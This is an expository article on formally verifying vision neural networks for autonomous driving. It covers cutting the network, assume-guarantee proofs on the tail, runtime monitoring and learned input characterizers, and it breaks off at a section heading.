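# Verifying a neural network by checking only its last layers under a monitored assumption

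## What neural network verification asks, and why large vision networks resist it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network never produces certain outputs for any input in a stated set. Unlike a test, which examines one input, a proof covers every input in the set, including those nobody thought to try. Verification of neural networks is a young branch of formal methods, the field that proves properties of hardware and software. Aviation already uses formal methods routinely. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes Astrée, a tool that checks C programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors.

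Networks that interpret camera images are among the hardest to verify. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to verify them. An engineer picks a layer near the output, called the cut layer, and splits the network after it into a front part and a tail. The engineer assumes that the features, the neuron values at the cut layer, stay inside a known region called the interface set. A solver then proves the property for the tail alone, and a runtime monitor checks the assumption on every image while the vehicle drives.

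### The verification query

A feed-forward network is a chain of functions, one per layer, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. With layers g1, g2, …, gL, the network computes f(x) = gL( … g2(g1(x)) … ). In a typical layer, every neuron takes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, most often the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

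A verification query consists of the network f, a set X of inputs, and a risk condition, which is a set of linear inequalities on the output that describe the behaviour to be ruled out. The solver checks whether f(x) meets the risk condition for some x in X. If so, it answers SAT (satisfiable) and returns that x as a counterexample. Otherwise it answers UNSAT (unsatisfiable), which means the network is safe for that set and condition.

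*Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and computes y = −max(0, 2·x1) + max(0, x1 − x2). If the risk condition is y ≤ −0.5, the query is SAT, because the input (0.3, 0.7) gives y = −0.6. With the condition y ≤ −3, the query is UNSAT, because the first term is never below −2 and the second is never negative.

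### How solvers answer it

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement for every formal method, but accept that a tool may have to be incomplete. An incomplete tool sometimes answers "unknown" or raises a false alarm about a safe network. Even when a method is sound in theory, its implementation can have bugs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on 50 queries in which the designers had hidden counterexamples, one in each query. Two of the competing tools returned UNSAT, meaning that no counterexample exists, on 12 and 18 of these queries.

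Exact solvers use the fact that a ReLU has two phases, either passing its input on or outputting zero. Once the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a single linear formula plus a constant, and checking the risk condition is easy. But N neurons can have up to 2^N combinations of phases. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logical search with arithmetic, split on one neuron at a time and discard impossible branches early. Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and leaves the search to a general optimiser. Both methods are complete, but the problem is NP-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

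Bound propagation takes less computation. It pushes ranges through the network layer by layer and produces an over-approximation of the output, a set that contains every possible value and perhaps some impossible ones. In the small network above, plain intervals give y between −2 and 1, while the true range is −2 to 0. The intervals rule out y ≤ −3 but not y ≥ 0.5, although both are impossible. They lose precision because they treat the two ReLU terms as independent, when both depend on x1. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains how a method called CROWN reduces this loss by bounding the output with linear functions of the original inputs, which keep track of such dependencies.

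Modern tools combine the two families in a scheme called branch and bound. They compute bounds first, and if these do not decide the query, they split a neuron into its two phases and compute the bounds again. One split is enough to decide the query y ≥ 0.5. If 2·x1 is not positive, both ReLUs output zero and y = 0. If it is positive, y is at most −x1, which is negative. The tool α,β-CROWN, which runs this scheme on graphics processors, won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

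### No formula over pixels for "the road bends right"

Cheng and colleagues studied direct perception, in which a network reads a camera image and outputs a few quantities that a controller can use directly, such as the next waypoint. The more usual design first detects objects and lane markings, then derives such quantities from them. They wanted to verify a property such as "if the road in the image bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left." The second half is simple to write down because the steering suggestion is an output, so "strongly to the left" can be expressed as an inequality.

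The first half is hard to state, and this difficulty is the specification obstacle. The inputs are pixel values, and nobody can write inequalities over pixels that define which images show a road bending to the right. A person can judge any single image, but a solver needs a description of the entire set X, which exists only as a long series of human judgements.

Dropping the condition and letting X contain every possible image, with each pixel anywhere between 0 and 1, gives a set that is easy to write down but nearly useless. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) puts the number of distinct colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels at 256 to the power of 1,800,000. Almost all of them are noise that no camera on a road would ever record. A solver needs only one violating point to answer SAT, whether that point is a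 photograph or noise. An engineer will reasonably reject a noise image as proof that the network can steer left, because it shows no road and gives no information about the images that do. Cheng and colleagues observe that with such blanket bounds on the input it is hard to get any useful result for a deep perception network, whichever type of over-approximation the analysis uses.

Most published work instead studies local robustness. The engineer takes one photograph, lets every pixel vary by a small amount ε, and proves that the network's answer stays the same or nearly so. A formula can describe this set of images, but the proof covers only images very close to the original photograph. Even a thousand such proofs, each for a different image of a right-hand bend, do not cover a photograph of another bend.

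### How large a network can be verified whole

Scalability would remain an obstacle even if somebody found the missing formula. Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the images have up to millions of pixels and the networks up to millions of neurons, and exact search is exponential in the worst case. Tools have improved a great deal since 2019, and the competition gives the best public measure of that progress. The figures below are for α,β-CROWN, and "solved" counts both proofs and counterexamples.

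| Image classifier in VNN-COMP 2025 | Parameters | Queries solved | Of which proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 100 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 137 |
| Two small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 | 125 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 17 |

VGG16, in the last row, is a full-size classifier of ordinary photographs, but its queries are easier than its size suggests because each covers only inputs close to one image. The queries range from a change in a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values. When the input can change only slightly, most ReLUs stay in the same phase, and a solver never has to split on those. The difficulty of a query therefore depends on how much variation the input set allows as well as on the number of parameters, and a set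 containing every right-hand bend in every weather would allow far more variation.

The residual-network and transformer percentages understate what the tool can do on an average image, because those who proposed the queries had removed the ones that basic CROWN could already prove, and each query had a limit of 100 seconds. But the transformer percentage also overstates what the tool can do on larger transformers. The designers cut the number of layers and attention heads to make verification possible, and their networks classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. Even on these smaller networks, more than a third of the queries ran out of time or ended without an answer.

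Kaulen and colleagues also describe a benchmark that avoids the specification obstacle. Its network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, but the designers placed an image generator in front of the network, so the input is four numbers: the aircraft's offset from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that vary the surroundings. A condition on the aircraft's position is then an ordinary inequality. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 queries. Their proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, which may differ from those of the real camera.

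Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take about 4 gigabytes, before the tool stores any bounds. By splitting the weights across two graphics processors, they cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide fully connected networks, and they obtained a complete UNSAT result for the larger of the CIFAR-100 networks. They also found that during branch and bound, the adjustable bounding parameters that α,β-CROWN keeps for each neuron take up more memory than the weights. Swisa and Katz still see a substantial gap between the networks that current techniques can handle and those that real applications need. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced another round of the competition for July 2026.

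Another approach is to design a driving network to be small enough to verify from the start. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, using a toy vehicle on a track of LEGO road plates. The network had to locate the centre of the track in a camera image. To keep verification tractable, they shrank the images from 224 by 224 pixels in colour to 112 by 112 in greyscale and built a network with 234,136 parameters, about one six-hundredth as many as VGG16. The property to be verified was local robustness, which means that a small change in the pixels should move the predicted centre only slightly.

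They could not obtain a proof with any of the tools they tried. Without modification, α,β-CROWN did not suit a network that outputs coordinates instead of a class. Of four other verifiers, one returned "unknown", two could not process the network's operations, and one stopped with an error. A sixth tool, NNV, produced bounds, but they were wide. For a change of 0.001 in the normalised pixel values, it placed the horizontal coordinate of the track's centre between 9 and 107 in an image 112 pixels wide. For a change of 0.01, the bounds covered the full image in both directions. Bukhari and colleagues take these wide ranges as a sign that the network is sensitive to its input, but the bounds could equally be loose, since an over-approximation may be far wider than the range of outputs that really occur. They trace part of the trouble to the max-pooling and tanh layers, which many tools handle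 badly or not at all. Shrinking the network therefore addressed only one of the problems, its size.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Software engineers met a similar difficulty long before neural networks: whole systems were too large to check in one piece. Assume-guarantee reasoning is one of their answers. Păsăreanu and colleagues state its simplest form, for a system made of two components M1 and M2:

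- M1 satisfies the property P, provided that an assumption A holds.
- M2 guarantees A.
- Hence M1 and M2 together satisfy P.

Each of the two checks concerns only one component, so nobody has to analyse the combined system. Păsăreanu and colleagues use the example of an emergency brake, where M1 is the braking system and the vehicle, and M2 is the network that classifies traffic lights. The contract for M1 is that the vehicle stops within three seconds if M1 receives the class "red". It must also be shown that the network classifies red lights as red, but the researchers could hope to prove this only in regions of the input space around clusters of training images. They call the resulting evidence conditional, and they want run-time guards to detect inputs outside those regions and trigger a fail-safe action.

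In that example the network is one component among several, whereas Cheng and colleagues split the network itself into two components. The tail takes the place of M1, and the front part takes the place of M2. P is the safety property, and A is the statement that the features lie in the interface set. The solver then has to search only the interface set and the few layers of the tail, not the input pixels.

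The premise about the front part is the one at risk. It can be made true for free by choosing as interface set every list of numbers of the right length, but the tail then has to be safe for feature values that no image produces, and the proof will usually fail. Bound propagation through the front part gives a smaller set, written S, for which the premise is itself proved; S may still be too coarse. The practical alternative is a set S̃ that encloses the features of the training images. It is tighter and leaves out much of what only noise would produce. But the premise is then known to hold for the training images and for nothing else. If a new image sends the features outside S̃, the proof about the tail remains valid and has no bearing on that image. (A later tool, CoVeNN, sets out to prove the premise instead of watching it.)

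Cheng, Huang, Brunner and Hashemi moved in this direction when describing their method. The first three were then at fortiss, a research institute of the state of Bavaria, and Hashemi was at Audi, whose waypoint network served as the test case. In the abstract of the first version, from April 2019, they proposed to analyse the network only from the shared neurons onward "without losing soundness". That is correct for S but not for S̃, which they describe in the body of the same paper as a possible under-approximation, adding that a proof based on it is to be accepted conditionally. They used S̃ on the Audi network, so their results there are conditional. When they presented the work at DATE 2020, a European conference on electronic design, the abstract no longer mentioned soundness. It called the method a "novel assume-guarantee based verification approach", a term that in the first version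 had appeared only in the body.

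## Choosing where to cut the network, and why the last layers are easier to check

F denotes the front part of the network and T the tail. For an image x, the features are z = F(x), a list of d numbers, and the whole network is f(x) = T(F(x)).

The solver is given the features z, not the image, so the condition on the input must also be expressed in terms of z. Cheng and colleagues do this with an input property characterizer h, a small classifier trained on labelled images. It takes z as input and returns 1 if it classifies the image as having the property, such as a road that bends right. Their two lemmas assume that h is correct for every possible input.

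### What the split preserves

Lemma 1 concerns the crudest interface set, all lists of d real numbers. If no such list z has both h(z) = 1 and an output T(z) that meets the risk condition, the network is safe for that property and risk condition.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose the network were unsafe. Then some image x with the property would give an output f(x) that meets the risk condition. Its features z = F(x) would have h(z) = 1, because h makes no mistakes, and T(z) = f(x) would meet the risk condition. But z is a list of d real numbers, and by assumption no such list satisfies both conditions.

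Lemma 2 replaces the set of all lists with a smaller set S that provably contains F(x) for every input x. If no z in S has both h(z) = 1 and an output that meets the risk condition, the network is safe. The same proof works because the features of any counterexample image would have to lie in S.

Neither lemma works in reverse. If the solver finds a violating z, the network may still be safe, because perhaps no image produces that z. The small network from the previous section, y = −max(0, 2·x1) + max(0, x1 − x2), is an example. It has no characterizer, and its inputs again range over −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1. If we cut it just after the two ReLUs and call their values a and b, the tail is y = b − a.

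| Features the solver may choose | Risk condition y ≤ −3 | Risk condition y ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair (a, b) | SAT, for example at (5, 0) | SAT, for example at (0, 1) |
| Box: a from 0 to 2, b from 0 to 1 | UNSAT | SAT, for example at (0, 1) |
| Exact set: a from 0 to 2, b from 0 to a/2 | UNSAT | UNSAT |

No input produces the pair (0, 1). If a = 0, then x1 is not positive, so x1 − x2 is not positive either and b must be 0. In general, b never exceeds a/2, and the pairs that occur fill a triangle. The box does not capture this relation, just as the plain intervals in the previous section did not, so it cannot rule out y ≥ 0.5. A failed check like this does not show whether the property holds, which the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes as a general limitation of over-approximation.

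Checking the tail on the exact set of features always gives the same answer as checking the whole network. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) prove this for image classifiers in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, where they call the front part the encoder and the tail the head. Their specifications combine basic statements that the network predicts a given class with basic statements that one concept is more strongly present in the image than another (wheels more than ears, for a truck). Let B be a set of inputs and F(B) its exact image, the set of all features that the front part produces from B. According to their Theorem 1, the network satisfies a specification on every input in B if and only if the tail satisfies it on every z in F(B).

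The proof starts with a single input x. The predicted class depends on x only through its features F(x), and so does the strength of a concept, because the method computes it from those features. Each basic statement is therefore true of x in the whole network exactly when it is true of F(x) in the tail, and the same holds for statements built from these with "and", "or" and "not". Every input in B has its features in F(B), and every member of F(B) comes from at least one input in B, so a violation in the whole network on B gives a violation in the tail on F(B), and vice versa.

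The argument also applies to the queries of Cheng and colleagues, because h, too, takes only the features as input. It doesn't depend on what the front part contains or where the cut lies. All loss therefore comes from replacing the exact image with a simpler set, not from the split itself.

In practice engineers have to make that replacement. Even when B is a plain box of pixel values, its exact image under a ReLU network can be a union of enormously many polytopes, one for each combination of phases that occurs. When B is meant to be "images a camera on this road could record", the specification obstacle also returns. Mangal and colleagues call the mathematical description of realistic inputs an unsolved challenge, and use boxes around the features of dataset images instead. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising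 Solvers*, propose the same kind of split in order to run verification on Ising machines, special hardware that searches over a limited number of binary variables. They bound the front part on an ordinary computer and leave only the tail to the Ising machine. They use a box in place of the exact image, and note that this keeps soundness but gives up completeness.

### Why the tail is easier to check

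The most obvious saving is in case splits. Li and colleagues use a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLUs, and 10 outputs. Its 96 ReLUs have up to 2^96 combinations of phases. A cut after the first hidden layer leaves 32 ReLUs and about four billion combinations, and a cut after the second leaves none at all, since the last step is a weighted sum. (If a characterizer is in use, its own neurons have to be added to the count.)

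Deeper networks also take more memory to verify. Duong, Shriver and colleagues, who built the tool CoVeNN, measured this on residual networks in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. On a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could handle networks of up to nine residual blocks but ran out of memory on deeper ones.

Checking only the tail can save fewer case splits than you would expect from the number of neurons removed, because a wide interface set leaves the phase of more ReLUs undecided. If a tail has 32 neurons and the box is loose, more of those neurons may be undecided than when the solver starts from a tiny change to one photograph.

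The solver also searches a space with fewer dimensions. A camera image can have millions of values, whereas the ResNet18 classifier that Mangal and colleagues studied has 512 features before its last layer. Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason why dimension matters. Fixing the phases of several ReLUs imposes linear inequalities on the input, and many combinations of phases are contradictory. By Helly's theorem, if such inequalities in n dimensions contradict each other, then some group of n + 1 or fewer already does. A solver that finds this small group can discard every combination containing it, as long as the phases of the earlier layers stay the same. On a network with four inputs and 24 ReLUs, discarding combinations this way reduced the average solving time at the largest perturbation from 20.6 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

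That result doesn't directly help much with 512 features, where a contradiction might involve up to 513 inequalities. A hidden layer can also have more values than the input. *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (2024) verifies networks that reconstruct a signal from a few measurements. These networks begin by making several scaled copies of the measurements, so their first layer is larger than their input.

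Bounding error is another cost that grows with depth. Li and colleagues derive a worst-case formula for a method that replaces each activation function with steps of width Δ. The resulting error in the output margin is at most C·Δ, with

C = 2 · Σ_l M_l · Π_{r>l} (M_r · ‖W_r‖),

where M_l is the steepest slope of the activation in layer l, and ‖W_r‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron of layer r. The product means that every later layer multiplies an error made in layer l. If each layer can double an error, an error of 0.01 made in the first of ten layers may reach 5.12 at the output, while the same error made in the ninth layer reaches at most 0.02.

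Starting at the cut removes the error terms for the early layers, but whether the error disappears depends on how the engineer obtains the interface set. If the engineer computes S by propagating bounds through the front part of the network, the error accumulated there makes S too large. The estimated set S̃ avoids this error, which is much of its appeal, but the engineer only assumes that new images stay inside it.

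The type of operation matters as well as the number. In the Audi network, the layers near the output are all either ReLU or batch normalisation, which after training just multiplies each value by a fixed number and adds another. The risk condition is also linear. Cheng and colleagues say this is why exact solvers are usable, and they translated the query into a mixed-integer program. For the ResNet18 classifier, the tail is a single linear layer from 512 features to 10 classes, and no query took the solver more than a few seconds. Operations that are hard for a solver to handle can stay in the front part, which the solver doesn't check. Bukhari and colleagues tried to verify their small track-following network whole, so they couldn't leave out its max-pooling and tanh layers. The advantage disappears if the tail contains such operations, and Mangal and colleagues say that a nonlinear tail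 would need a more powerful solver than the one they used.

These savings are computational and would be just as large for a network with random weights. In a trained network, the late features may also correspond to things people have words for. Cheng and colleagues describe the neurons near the output as representing high-level features, and Mangal and colleagues describe the encoder as turning pixels into such features, from which the head chooses a label. If so, "the road bends right" may correspond to a region of feature space that a small classifier can pick out, which addresses the specification obstacle.

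The two kinds of advantage also need different evidence. An engineer can count the neurons and dimensions of a tail before starting, but whether the features carry a given concept has to be tested for each trained network and concept, and they may not carry it. Mangal and colleagues warn that a network may entangle several concepts, so that no single direction in feature space represents any one of them.

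### How late to cut

If the cut is at the input, the tail is the whole network, and checking it is ordinary verification. If the cut is at the output, the tail contains no layers. The interface set is then a set of outputs, and the proof shows only that the network is safe whenever its output is not one of the dangerous ones. That is true of every network, so the runtime monitor has to catch every dangerous output. Between these extremes, moving a layer from the tail to the front part makes the proof easier but proves less about the network.

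A late cut can also make the input condition hard to detect from the features at that layer. Cheng and colleagues found that a characterizer for the bend of the road worked on the Audi network, but they could hardly build one for some other properties, such as the presence of traffic participants in adjacent lanes. The classifier they trained on the late features for that property acted almost "like fair coin flipping". The late features may carry little information about a car in the next lane because it may hardly matter for choosing the next waypoint, whereas the curve of the road matters a great deal.

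The features may still have contained the information, since a classifier also does no better than chance if it is too simple for the way they encode the property, or if it has seen too few examples. Cheng and colleagues report no accuracy figures and no attempt at earlier layers. Training the same classifier at several cuts would have helped to distinguish these cases. If accuracy had risen steadily towards the input, the information would have been lost in the layers between.

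But if the features really were independent of adjacent traffic, the output would be too, because it is computed from them. The network would then suggest any maneuver, including a move to the left, just as often with a car alongside as on an otherwise empty road. So a failed characterizer can indicate a problem with the network as well as prevent the proof. Cheng and colleagues hint at this when they say that, although they cannot prove safety under such a condition, it should be possible to construct a counterexample by collecting more data or perturbing images adversarially.

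An engineer in this position can cut earlier and accept a harder query, or drop the condition and try to prove that the tail is safe for the entire interface set. The second option needs no characterizer, but it requires the network to avoid the risky output on every road, and a useful network will fail a requirement like "never steer far to the left".

### The information-bottleneck explanation

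Cheng and colleagues explain the adjacent-lane result with the information-bottleneck theory of deep learning, which Tishby and Zaslavsky set out in 2015. The theory uses mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For an input X, features Z and correct output Y, I(X;Z) measures how much information the features retain about the input, and I(Z;Y) measures how much they reveal about the correct output.

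*Information Bottleneck* (2021) summarises a 2017 finding, reported by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, that training has two phases. In the fitting phase, I(Z;Y) rises while the network's error falls. In the compression phase, I(X;Z) falls as the network discards details of the input, which they argued makes it generalise better. On this account, a network that reduces a large image to a waypoint will have discarded information about the neighbouring cars by its last layers.

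In a chain of layers, no layer can contain information about the image that the layer before it lacked, so an earlier cut always gives a characterizer at least as much information as a later one. Researchers disagree about whether training generally causes networks to compress.

Saxe and colleagues objected that the compression came from the activation function. Tanh flattens out at both ends, so large positive inputs all end up near one value and large negative inputs near another, whereas ReLU flattens out only on the negative side. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, compares the same network with each activation function. The tanh version compresses, but in the ReLU version the mutual information with the input seems to keep rising during training in every ReLU layer, and only the final sigmoid layer compresses. *Information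 Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard convolutional networks even with tanh.

Other results at least partly support information bottleneck theory. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used improved estimators of mutual information and also found compression in networks without saturating activations. The amount varied a lot with the activation function and the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. Cao, Khan and Cheng (2023), in *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory*, defend the theory by reinterpreting it with an auxiliary function, which they say explains why linear networks show no compression.

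The theory is at best a plausible explanation of the Audi result. The late layers of that network use ReLU, the case on which the experiments disagree. Even with a reliable figure for total compression, an engineer would not know which details had been lost, since a layer could keep most of its information about the image and still lose the neighbouring cars. In practice, an engineer can check a possible cut by training a characterizer for the property in question and testing it on images it has not seen.

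### Cuts in networks with skip connections

So far the network has been a simple chain, in which everything the tail uses passes through the cut layer. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers and add them back later. The lemmas apply only when f(x) = T(F(x)), so the tail must compute the output from the features alone. This means that every path from input to output in the network's graph must pass through the cut.

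A cut can fail if a skip connection carries information around it. For example, consider a residual block that receives a single number z, computes h = max(0, z), and outputs z − h, where the skip connection carries z around the ReLU. If an engineer cuts at h alone, z = −1 and z = −5 both give h = 0, but the outputs are −1 and −5. No function of h can return both outputs for h = 0, so there is no tail to verify.

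The engineer can repair the cut by including the value on the skip connection, so that the features are the pair (z, h). This is valid, but the bounds are loose. If z ranges from −5 to 5, then h ranges from 0 to 5, and a box over the pair allows outputs from −10 to 5. The true outputs run only from −5 to 0. The box allows more because it does not represent how h depends on z. Cutting just before the block avoids the problem. The single feature is then z, the block belongs to the tail, and one case split gives the exact range. A cut just after the block, at the sum, also needs only one feature. The natural places to cut a residual network are therefore the boundaries between blocks. Mangal and colleagues cut ResNet18 after the last block, just before the final linear layer, where no skip connection crosses the cut.

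CoVeNN chooses cuts automatically, and Duong and colleagues require the inputs of each subnetwork to form a cut of the computation graph. Among the valid cuts, the tool prioritises those at the input of a layer, because existing verifiers handle such shapes well, and those with few values, because the assumption then has fewer dimensions. It also prioritises late cuts, and the largest subnetworks a verifier can manage, which leaves fewer to check. It divided residual networks of 38 and 56 layers into two parts, and one of 110 layers into three. Cheng and colleagues say only that the cut should be close to the output.

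Some designs have no narrow place to cut. In the network of *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, every hidden layer has a skip connection from the first layer, so if the cut is at a hidden layer, the tail also needs the first layer's values as inputs. Those values are only scaled copies of the measurements, so the tail can take the measurements instead, but it still has more inputs than the whole network had. Removing the skip connections would not have solved this, because without them the network gave correct answers only in the easiest settings.

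## Describing which inputs the claim is about

Nobody can write a formula for "the road bends strongly to the right", so the input property characterizer h serves as a substitute. Cheng and colleagues borrowed the idea from zero-shot learning, where researchers add detectors for additional attributes to an existing network, usually near its output.

### Building the characterizer

The procedure has five steps:

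1. A person labels each image in a collection with 1 if the road bends strongly to the right and with 0 if it doesn't.
2. The engineer runs every image through the front part F and records its features z = F(x).
3. The engineer trains a small neural network, h, to predict the label from the features. The original network keeps its weights, because changing them would change the network under verification.
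4. The engineer connects h to the cut layer, next to the tail T, so that both take the same features as input.
5. The solver searches the interface set for a z with h(z) = 1 whose output T(z) meets the risk condition.

The last step is an ordinary verification query. A binary classifier h usually computes a score s(z) and returns 1 when the score is at least 0, so the condition h(z) = 1 is the linear inequality s(z) ≥ 0 on one extra output.

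A decision tree can replace the small network. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) replicates a method that records neuron values for labelled images and trains a tree to predict from them whether the property is present. Each path through the tree is a short list of conditions, such as "neuron 12 is above 0.4 and neuron 31 is at most 1.7". A solver can use these conditions without additional ReLUs, but the engineer must run one query for every path that ends in "present". As *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) explains, the method builds a separate tree for each property, so one image can have several properties at once.

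Another approach starts from the desired output. In *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks*, Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora (2020) take an input on which the network behaves as desired and compute a region around it, bounded by linear inequalities, where the network provably still does. Applied to a tail, this would give a region of features in which the network never steers far left, and an engineer could count how many labelled right-hand bends fall inside it. But their main experiment used a network with only 22 hidden neurons that predicts diabetes from medical measurements.

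### Two assumptions of perfection

Cheng and colleagues make two assumptions about h. The first, perfect training, is that h gives the correct answer for every image in its training data. The second, perfect generalization, is that h gives the correct answer for every possible input, so h(F(x)) = 1 exactly when x has the property.

An engineer can check perfect training by running h on the training images, but nobody can check perfect generalization. Doing so would require comparing h with the missing formula for right-hand bends, and that formula would make h unnecessary. The assumption also covers images without a clear correct answer, such as a bend that people may disagree about calling "strong", or pure noise, for which the question makes no sense.

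No classifier h can generalize perfectly if the front part of the network turns a right-hand bend and a straight road into the same features, because h must give both the same answer and will be wrong about one of them. This may be why the characterizer for adjacent traffic failed.

The safety proof needs only half of this assumption, that h = 1 for every image with the property. If h also returns 1 for some straight roads, the solver searches more features than necessary and may find a violation unrelated to right-hand bends. This can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one. The dangerous mistakes are right-hand bends for which h returns 0, because the solver leaves their features out of the search.

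An engineer can therefore reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. If h returns 1 whenever the score is at least −1 instead of 0, it misses fewer bends but raises more false alarms, and the property becomes harder to prove. Having h return 1 for every input is the same as dropping the condition.

### What a guarantee of 1 − γ means

Cheng and colleagues also consider how much of the proof still holds when h makes mistakes. They divide images into four cases and give each a probability, with example numbers in brackets.

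| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| h returns 1 | α (0.18) | β (0.02) |
| h returns 0 | γ (0.02) | 1 − α − β − γ (0.78) |

If the solver answers UNSAT and the features of every image lie in the interface set, the proof covers all images in the top row. Images in the bottom right cell can't violate the property, which concerns only right-hand bends. That leaves the images in the γ cell, which show right-hand bends but aren't covered by the proof. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the correctness claim holds with probability 1 − γ.

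In the example this is 98%, so an image drawn at random from all images violates the property with probability at most 2%. But 78% of the images count as successes only because they show no right-hand bend and h does not classify them as one. To get the figure for right-hand bends alone, an engineer has to divide the 2% by their share of the images, α + γ = 0.20. The result is 0.02/0.20 = 10%, which means the proof does not cover one right-hand bend in ten.

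The difference grows as the property becomes rarer. If only 1% of images show a right-hand bend and h always returns 0, then γ = 0.01 and the formula gives a guarantee of 99%. The solver also returns UNSAT immediately, whatever the tail computes, because no features satisfy h(z) = 1. The share of right-hand bends that h detects, α/(α + γ), is more informative. It is 90% in the first example and 0% in this one.

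Cheng and colleagues also require that the network's output not meet the risk condition on any right-hand bend that h misses in its own training data. An engineer can check this by running the network on each missed image. Without this condition, someone could claim a 98% guarantee even though the network steers far left on a known image of a right-hand bend. If h is perfect on its training data, there are no missed images to check. For the useless classifier, the condition amounts to testing the network on every labelled right-hand bend, which is sensible but proves nothing about new images.

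The network may still handle all of the missed images correctly, so γ is an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

### Estimating γ from held-out images

Cheng and colleagues give no estimate of γ for the Audi network. To estimate it, an engineer would collect new images at random from the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, have people label them, and count the right-hand bends that h misses. These images should not be used to train h or choose its threshold. The front part should not have been trained on them either, because its features may separate images from its training set more cleanly than new ones.

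Suppose the engineer collects 1,000 images, 200 of which show right-hand bends, and h misses 20 of those 200. The estimate of γ is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. The share of right-hand bends missed is 10%, with an interval of about 7% to 15%. The second interval is wider because it is based on only 200 images.

If h misses none of n right-hand bends in a test, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is still about 3/n. To show that h misses fewer than one bend in a thousand, the engineer needs about 3,000 right-hand bends with no misses. These examples have to be independent, because 3,000 consecutive video frames of the same bend provide little more evidence than one image.

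A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but it assumes that future images come from the same conditions as the test images. Suppose h misses 8% of right-hand bends on dry roads and 48% in snow. If 5% of the bends in the test set are snowy, the overall miss rate is 10%. In a winter when half the bends are snowy, the miss rate rises to 28%, although neither the network nor h has changed. A larger test set with the same share of snow would only narrow the interval around 10%.

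γ depends on the roads, even if h always misses the same share of bends. If h misses 10% of right-hand bends, γ is 2% where such bends appear in a fifth of the images and 6% on a mountain road where they appear in three-fifths. Cheng and colleagues took their images from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. An estimate of γ from these images would apply to that segment and might not hold elsewhere.

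### When the characterizer and the tail share an error

A more fundamental objection to the characterizer is that it takes the same features as the tail, so if the front part produces misleading features for an image, both can be wrong about that image.

In a simple example, the front part of a network outputs a single number z, which estimates how sharply the road bends, with positive values for right-hand bends. The tail outputs a steering angle equal to z. The characterizer returns 1 when z is above 0.3, and the risk condition is a steering angle of −0.5 or less. The solver returns UNSAT because no number is both above 0.3 and at most −0.5. If glare on the road causes the front part to output z = −0.8 for a right-hand bend, the characterizer returns 0 and the network steers far left. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this image. A monitor that checks whether z is in its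 usual range raises no warning, because −0.8 is a normal value for a left-hand bend.

After a successful proof, any violation inside the interface set must occur on an input that h misses. If the network steers far left on a right-hand bend, h must have returned 0, because otherwise the solver would have found those features. The missed bends are therefore not a random sample of all bends. Suppose h misses 10% of right-hand bends, and the network steers far left on 1% of all right-hand bends. All these failures are among the missed bends, so the network fails on one in ten of those and on none of the others. Testing the network on bends that h detects would not reveal any of these failures.

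The best reply is that the tail can make mistakes of its own, and the proof rules these out. For instance, a network might have learned to steer left when an exit lane opens on the left. The features could show both the exit lane and a strong right-hand bend, and the tail might still give the exit lane more weight. A test set may not contain this combination, but the solver checks every combination in the interface set. The proof can also fail. Cheng and colleagues could not prove that the Audi network never suggests steering straight on a right-hand bend, though this does not show that the network would do so.

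This reply is convincing, but it changes the property being proved. The solver has proved that the network does not steer far left when h classifies its features as those of a right-hand bend. Testing on labelled images is still needed to check whether the network produces such features when the road really bends right.

### Detectors that look at the image themselves

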